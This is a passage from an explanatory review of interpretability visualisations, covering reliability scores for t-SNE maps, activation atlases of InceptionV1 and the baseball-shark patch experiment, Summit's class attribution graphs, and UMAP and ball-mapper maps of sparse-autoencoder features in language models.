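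They also compared four methods on a rolled-up sheet that t-SNE had wrongly split in two. The perturbation scores marked the split. scDEED and an older method, EMBEDR, rated most of the plot unreliable because they measure how well neighbourhoods are preserved rather than where a surface breaks. DynamicViz repeats the plot on random resamples of the data and measures how much each point's distances to its neighbours vary. It found the split but also marked both ends of the sheet. The inventors of the perturbation scores ran this comparison themselves, on a problem that suits those scores.

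Computing an exact perturbation score took 35 seconds per point on a laptop, or about two days for 5,000 images. Approximations and checking only the edges of clusters reduced the total to about 40 minutes. Computing the singularity scores for all 5,000 images took 16 seconds.

Both scores assume that changing one input hardly moves the other points. Liu and colleagues checked this on four datasets by adding one point to each, and the plots changed by only 3 to 7 per cent. The assumption fails for Bergam and colleagues' poison point, which made whole clusters disappear. The scores can't measure that effect because they treat the other points as fixed.

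## Activation atlases and maps of features

Reliability scores show which points on a map to distrust, but a dot doesn't show what the network detected. Karpathy's map replaces the dots with photographs, but the viewer has to guess which part of each photograph mattered. Activation grids show what a layer represents at each position, but only for one photograph. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* combines the map and the activation grid in a map of synthesised images that covers a million photographs.

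### From a million photographs to a grid of icons

Carter and colleagues build an atlas of one layer of InceptionV1, such as mixed4c, in five steps:

1. A program runs a million random photographs from ImageNet's training set through the network as far as that layer.
2. From each photograph it keeps the activation vector at one random position away from the edges. At mixed4c, this gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
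3. UMAP gives each vector two coordinates, so that similar vectors tend to lie close together.
4. The program lays a grid over the map and averages the original vectors in each cell.
5. It synthesises one image for each average. The icon can be larger where a cell holds more vectors.

The process takes several minutes to several hours. UMAP determines which vectors share a cell and where that cell is on the map, but the cell's icon is computed only from the original 512-number vectors.

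To visualise a vector *v*, a program would normally look for an image whose own activation vector *h* makes *h* · *v* as large as possible. Carter and colleagues instead maximise

(*h* · *v*) × cos(*h*, *v*)ⁿ = (*h* · *v*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (|*h*| |*v*|)ⁿ,

which puts more weight on the angle between the two vectors and less on their length. Suppose *v* is (2, 2), one image produces (6, 0) and another produces (2.5, 2.5). The plain products are 12 and 10, so the usual objective prefers the first image, which doesn't excite the second neuron at all. The cosines are 0.71 and 1, so with *n* = 1 the scores become 8.5 and 10, and the second image wins. Carter and colleagues also found that rescaling the activations so that all directions vary equally can improve the icons, though they don't fully understand why.

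Each cell also has a class label. The program estimates every vector's attribution to each class with the gradient method used for single photographs, averages these attributions over the cell, and prints the class with the highest average. In early layers the averages are small and the top class is fairly arbitrary, because a texture's contribution depends on its surroundings.

A few vectors can also dominate an average. If nine patches of sand each add 0.1 to the score for "sandbar" and one patch with an insect adds 2 to the score for "ant", the averages over the ten patches are 0.09 and 0.2. The label is then "ant", although nine of the ten patches show sand.

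### An icon for an activation that no input produced

Suppose a cell contains only the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), where the first neuron detects floppy ears and the second detects car wheels. Their average is (2, 2), so the icon may show something like a furry wheel. Neither of the photographs behind these vectors produced that combination, and perhaps no photograph would. Emphasizing angle doesn't fix this, because it only makes the icon match the unrepresentative average more closely.

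If the average is much shorter than the vectors that went into it, those vectors point in different directions. The two vectors here have length 4, but their average, (2, 2), has length 2.83, or 71 per cent of that. The figure would be 100 per cent for identical vectors and 32 per cent for ten vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. An atlas could fade the cells with low percentages. In some published atlases, a viewer can also zoom in to see a finer grid. If the furry wheel then splits into an ear and a wheel, the averaging produced it.

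A clustering algorithm would group vectors by their distances in the original space, so its averages would lie close to vectors the network really produces. Averaging within grid cells doesn't guarantee this. Carter and colleagues tried k-means, spherical k-means and DBSCAN, but found the resulting images subjectively worse and harder to interpret. They also preferred the grid because it keeps everything in the same place at every level of detail. These are good reasons to use a grid for browsing, but an icon that looks better isn't necessarily closer to what the layer represents. Carter and colleagues regard the choice between the two approaches as open.

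### Regions, layers and classes

At mixed4c, the top left of the atlas is full of animal heads. Fur, backs and legs lie below them, followed by bare ground, beaches and water. The other side has text and people. Few classes are for people, so the labels there are for things that people use, wear or do, such as "hammer", "bow tie" and "basketball". The people in the icons have a uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs.

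Atlases of several layers show how the network combines simpler features into more complex ones. At mixed4c, sand and water have separate icons that each support "sandbar", while at mixed5b a single icon contains both sand and water. The interface can also fade every icon that contributes little to a chosen class. For "fireboat" at mixed4d, this leaves regions of windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the network seems to use windows for both classes and to distinguish them by other features, such as water. Carter and colleagues say they cherry-picked these examples.

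An activation atlas can also show only the vectors that matter for one class. One filter keeps vectors whose strongest attribution is to that class, even if that attribution is weak, as with backgrounds. Another keeps vectors with a large attribution to the class, even if they support a different class more. Only the second filter would show that the network associates snorkels with fish. For these smaller collections, t-SNE generally gave better results than UMAP.

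### The baseball and the shark

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues plotted the difference between each vector's attributions to the two classes on the horizontal axis and used t-SNE to place similar vectors near each other on the vertical axis. In the plot comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", one icon on the shark side looked partly like a baseball. In layer mixed5b, the same kind of icon contributed to several ball classes, most strongly to "baseball". They concluded that one detector responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

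Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top answer to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". In another comparison, an icon that supported "steam locomotive" appeared on the "scuba diver" side of the plot, apparently because the network uses the same detector for air tanks. Pasting noodles onto a frying pan caused a weaker shift from the original class to "wok", which fits the noodles' position near the middle of the plot, where the attributions to the two classes differ little.

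Carter and colleagues then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the class they wanted to change. The patches changed the network's classification to the intended class in about 40% of images. This rose to about half when they used the most effective size and put each patch in whichever corner worked best. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the pictures weren't working merely by covering the original object.

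They attach several caveats to these figures. Not every pair of classes reveals such patches, and some icons have no effect when used as patches. They tested only one network. Adversarial patches, which a computer optimises to fool a network, work far more reliably, and a more systematic search would probably find better patches than a person looking at an atlas. The 1 in 2 figure also counts the best of several attempts per image, so it overstates the success rate of a single placement.

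Still, the experiment is better evidence than a description of the atlas's regions, because people used the atlas to predict how the network would behave and were often right. It is harder to judge how much the atlas helped them. Someone who knew only the class names might well have tried adding noodles to get "wok", but would be unlikely to try a baseball to get "shark". Asking people to propose patches without seeing an atlas would measure how much it helps.

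### Rare patterns, settings and comparisons

An atlas depends on the images sampled to make it. Carter and colleagues used training photographs to study what the network had learned, but they would need a sample of other pictures to study how it handles those. They also suggest making an atlas from an unfamiliar dataset to summarize its contents.

An atlas built from a million photographs can still omit a rare pattern. Suppose a pattern fills one position of the 14 × 14 grid in one photograph out of 10,000, so about 100 of the million photographs contain it. If the program picks one position per photograph and excludes only the outermost ring, it has a 1 in 144 chance of picking the pattern's position in each of those 100. The atlas would then include 0.7 vectors from the pattern on average. Even if one were included, averaging it with the other vectors in its cell would probably hide it.

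The map is also sensitive to the settings of UMAP and t-SNE, and the two algorithms can produce different atlases from the same vectors. Separate atlases are not aligned, so similar icons appear in unrelated places for two layers, or for two slightly different networks. Carter and colleagues therefore consider atlases inadequate for helping researchers improve a network step by step.

An atlas doesn't show how neurons combine. It is like a list of common words that leaves out how they are spelled. Carter and colleagues vaguely suspect that matrix factorisation could recover some of this structure.

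### Summaries by class in Summit

Atlases also leave out the connections between layers. *Summit*, a tool by Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), adds these connections and groups photographs by class instead of by position on a map. It uses all 1.2 million ImageNet training photographs, whereas an atlas uses one random activation vector from each photograph in a sample.

For each photograph, the program records every channel's highest activation at any position. It selects channels from the strongest down until they make up 3 per cent of the layer's total, then counts how often each channel is selected for each class. It also counts connections between channels in adjacent layers. To measure a connection's strength, it applies the weights that link the two channels and takes the largest resulting value at any position. For each receiving channel, it records the five strongest sources in each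 photograph.

These counts form a network of channels for each class, which is still too large to read. Summit trims it with Personalized PageRank, an algorithm that models a walker who follows links at random and sometimes jumps back to the channels with high activation counts. Summit keeps the channels visited most and shows a synthesised icon for each. When the viewer points at a channel, Summit also shows ten patches of photographs that excite it. Producing these graphs for all 1,000 classes took less than 24 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. Hohman and colleagues call the result an attribution graph. It summarises how often links were strong over a whole class, whereas the attribution graphs for language models trace estimated effects within one prompt.

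The graph for "tench", a fish, contains many detectors for fingers, hands and people. Detectors for fish and scales do not appear until layer mixed4d. Hohman and colleagues looked at the training photographs and found that most showed a person holding the fish. The graph for "lionfish", which has venomous spines that keep people from picking it up, has no detectors for people.

The graph only partly supports the conclusion that the network uses people to represent tench. If most photographs of tench contain hands, channels for hands will have high counts whether or not they affect the score for "tench". The graph ends at mixed5b, so none of its links measures that effect. Covering the hands in the photographs and recording how the score changes would test the conclusion.

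Summit's results show that high counts can mislead. Hohman and colleagues found five channels in the early layers that seemed important for many classes but detected irrelevant things, such as the image frame. They removed these channels and recomputed every graph.

Summit also has a map with one point per class, where classes lie close together if their photographs activate the same channels. UMAP starts each layer's map from the previous layer's layout, so viewers can follow a class through the network. "Horsecart" begins near machines such as harvesters and snowploughs, moves towards bison and oxen in the middle layers, and ends among machines again. A list beside the map ranks classes by similarity in the original counts, so viewers can check such a move without relying on the two-dimensional layout.

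Hohman and colleagues showed Summit to researchers in industry and government laboratories and planned long-term studies of its use. The evidence in their paper consists of cases they found themselves.

### Maps of features in language models

An atlas of a language model would need a readable text for each average vector, and optimised text is much harder to produce than optimised images. Some maps therefore show activation vectors as plain points. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) applies PCA and UMAP to activations from GPT-2 and LLaMA models and finds a clear separation between attention and MLP outputs in the middle of the network. This finding is more about the model's components than the meaning of the text.

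Another solution is to make each point a feature from a sparse autoencoder. This requires no averaging, and the viewer can open a page of examples for any point. But unlike an activation atlas, such a map doesn't show how common things are, because a feature that fires on one token in ten and a feature that fires on one in ten million each get one point.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) made maps of this kind for a one-layer language model. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same activations and used UMAP to plot the features' directions together in two dimensions. One interactive map contains 512 features from a small autoencoder and 4,096 from a larger one. Features for Arabic script form a cluster, as do features for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

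Combining features from autoencoders of different sizes shows how broad features split into narrower ones. The smallest autoencoder has one feature for base64. The one with 4,096 features has three, which respond mainly to letters, to digits, and to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues hadn't expected the third. They suggest studying a model through a few coarse features first and then through finer ones, much as a viewer zooms in on an atlas. But the features don't form a simple tree, because they can merge as well as split.

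Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extended this to Claude 3 Sonnet, using autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They measured the closeness of features by cosine similarity and provided an interactive UMAP plot. They found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio near one for the Golden Gate Bridge, with features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away and those for tourist attractions in other countries further still. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest autoencoder corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The features around "inner conflict" didn't separate cleanly into clusters, although different parts of that neighbourhood had different themes.

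In announcing this work, Anthropic concluded that the model's organisation of concepts matches human ideas of similarity "at least somewhat". The examples support this cautious claim, but they cover only a few neighbourhoods, and features may be close for reasons other than shared meaning. Bricken and colleagues, for example, conjecture that features have similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's output.

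A concept's absence from these maps is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest autoencoder. About 65 per cent of that autoencoder's features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Concepts that were rare in the training text usually had no feature of their own. The model may still represent such a concept through a combination of features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

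### Different meanings of "near"

A map of features based on their directions isn't always useful. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studies features of two models trained on the gene activity of single cells. UMAP turned the features' directions into "structureless point clouds", which the paper attributes to the directions being almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0007. The average alone can't establish that, because it would also be 0.0007 if 5,000 features formed groups of ten, with a cosine of 0.4 inside each group and 0 elsewhere. Each feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour would be more informative. In place of the UMAP layout, the paper draws a network linking features that are active together.

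Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, map features by their labels. GPT-5 mini wrote a label for each of 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small language model, based on the 16 passages that activated it most. Another model turned the labels into vectors. The top level of the map shows only selected landmarks, and choosing one brings up the features it represents. This keeps a large map readable. In one case, 20 features under a single landmark separated into groups for programming symbols, placeholders and list markers.

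A map of labels also reproduces the labeller's mistakes. The instructions to GPT-5 mini marked each activating token with double angle brackets, and several labels describe these brackets as part of what the feature detects. The "placeholder markers" group may therefore come partly from the instructions. These features could lie far apart on a map of directions.

| Map | Each item | Items are near each other if |
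|---|---|---|
| Activation atlas | Average of the vectors in a cell | UMAP placed their vectors in neighbouring cells |
| Class map in Summit | A class | Their photographs strongly activate the same channels |
| Bricken and colleagues | A feature | Their directions are similar |
| Network of the single-cell features | A feature | They are often active together |
| Marcílio-Jr and Eler | A feature | Their labels have similar meanings |

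*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that selects, from about 65,000 features in a layer of Gemma 2 2B, those whose labels resemble concepts on a list, such as animals and foods. It then displays the selected features' directions in a UMAP plot and in a ball mapper graph, which groups features by distance in the original space.

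A program builds the graph by covering the features with balls of a fixed radius, drawing one node per ball and linking two nodes if their balls share a feature. For example, if four features lay on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 5, balls of radius 1 around 0, 2 and 5 would cover them all. The first two balls share the feature at 1, so their nodes are linked, while the third node has no links. Every feature in a node is within the radius of the ball's centre, wherever the node appears on the screen.

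Two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space. UMAP distorted the distance between them, but the graph put them in the same node. Another node contained features for sugar, honey and bee, which connected the foods to the animals. The selection of features still depends on their labels. For example, a search for "fox" returned features about Fox News, whose nearest neighbour was a feature for "wolf". Perhaps those features also relate to the animal, and their labels are too narrow.

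### Maps compared with ranked lists

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examines models that detect suicidal ideation, uses its UMAP plots of features mainly for exploration. A researcher with a specific question may do better with a sorted table. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built such a table for a model that classifies news articles into four topics. To study a particular mistake, a user can rank the 6,144 features by, for example, how often the articles that activate them are about science or technology but misclassified as business.

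Five doctoral students who work on interpretability each spent 30 minutes with the tool. They generally found the rankings clear and helpful, but wanted to see whole articles, partly to check whether the model or the article's given topic was wrong. Several also wanted to find groups of related features, especially features that are active together. A map could show such groups, although maps based on directions or labels don't directly show which features are active together. No group in the study used a map, so the study doesn't show which display would have helped the students more.

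Some displays combine a ranking with a map. In the plot where Carter and colleagues found the baseball, the horizontal axis ranked vectors by how much more they supported one class than the other. A plain list in that order would also have put the baseball icon towards the shark end. t-SNE arranged the icons vertically so that similar ones were close together, which may have made the pattern easier to notice.
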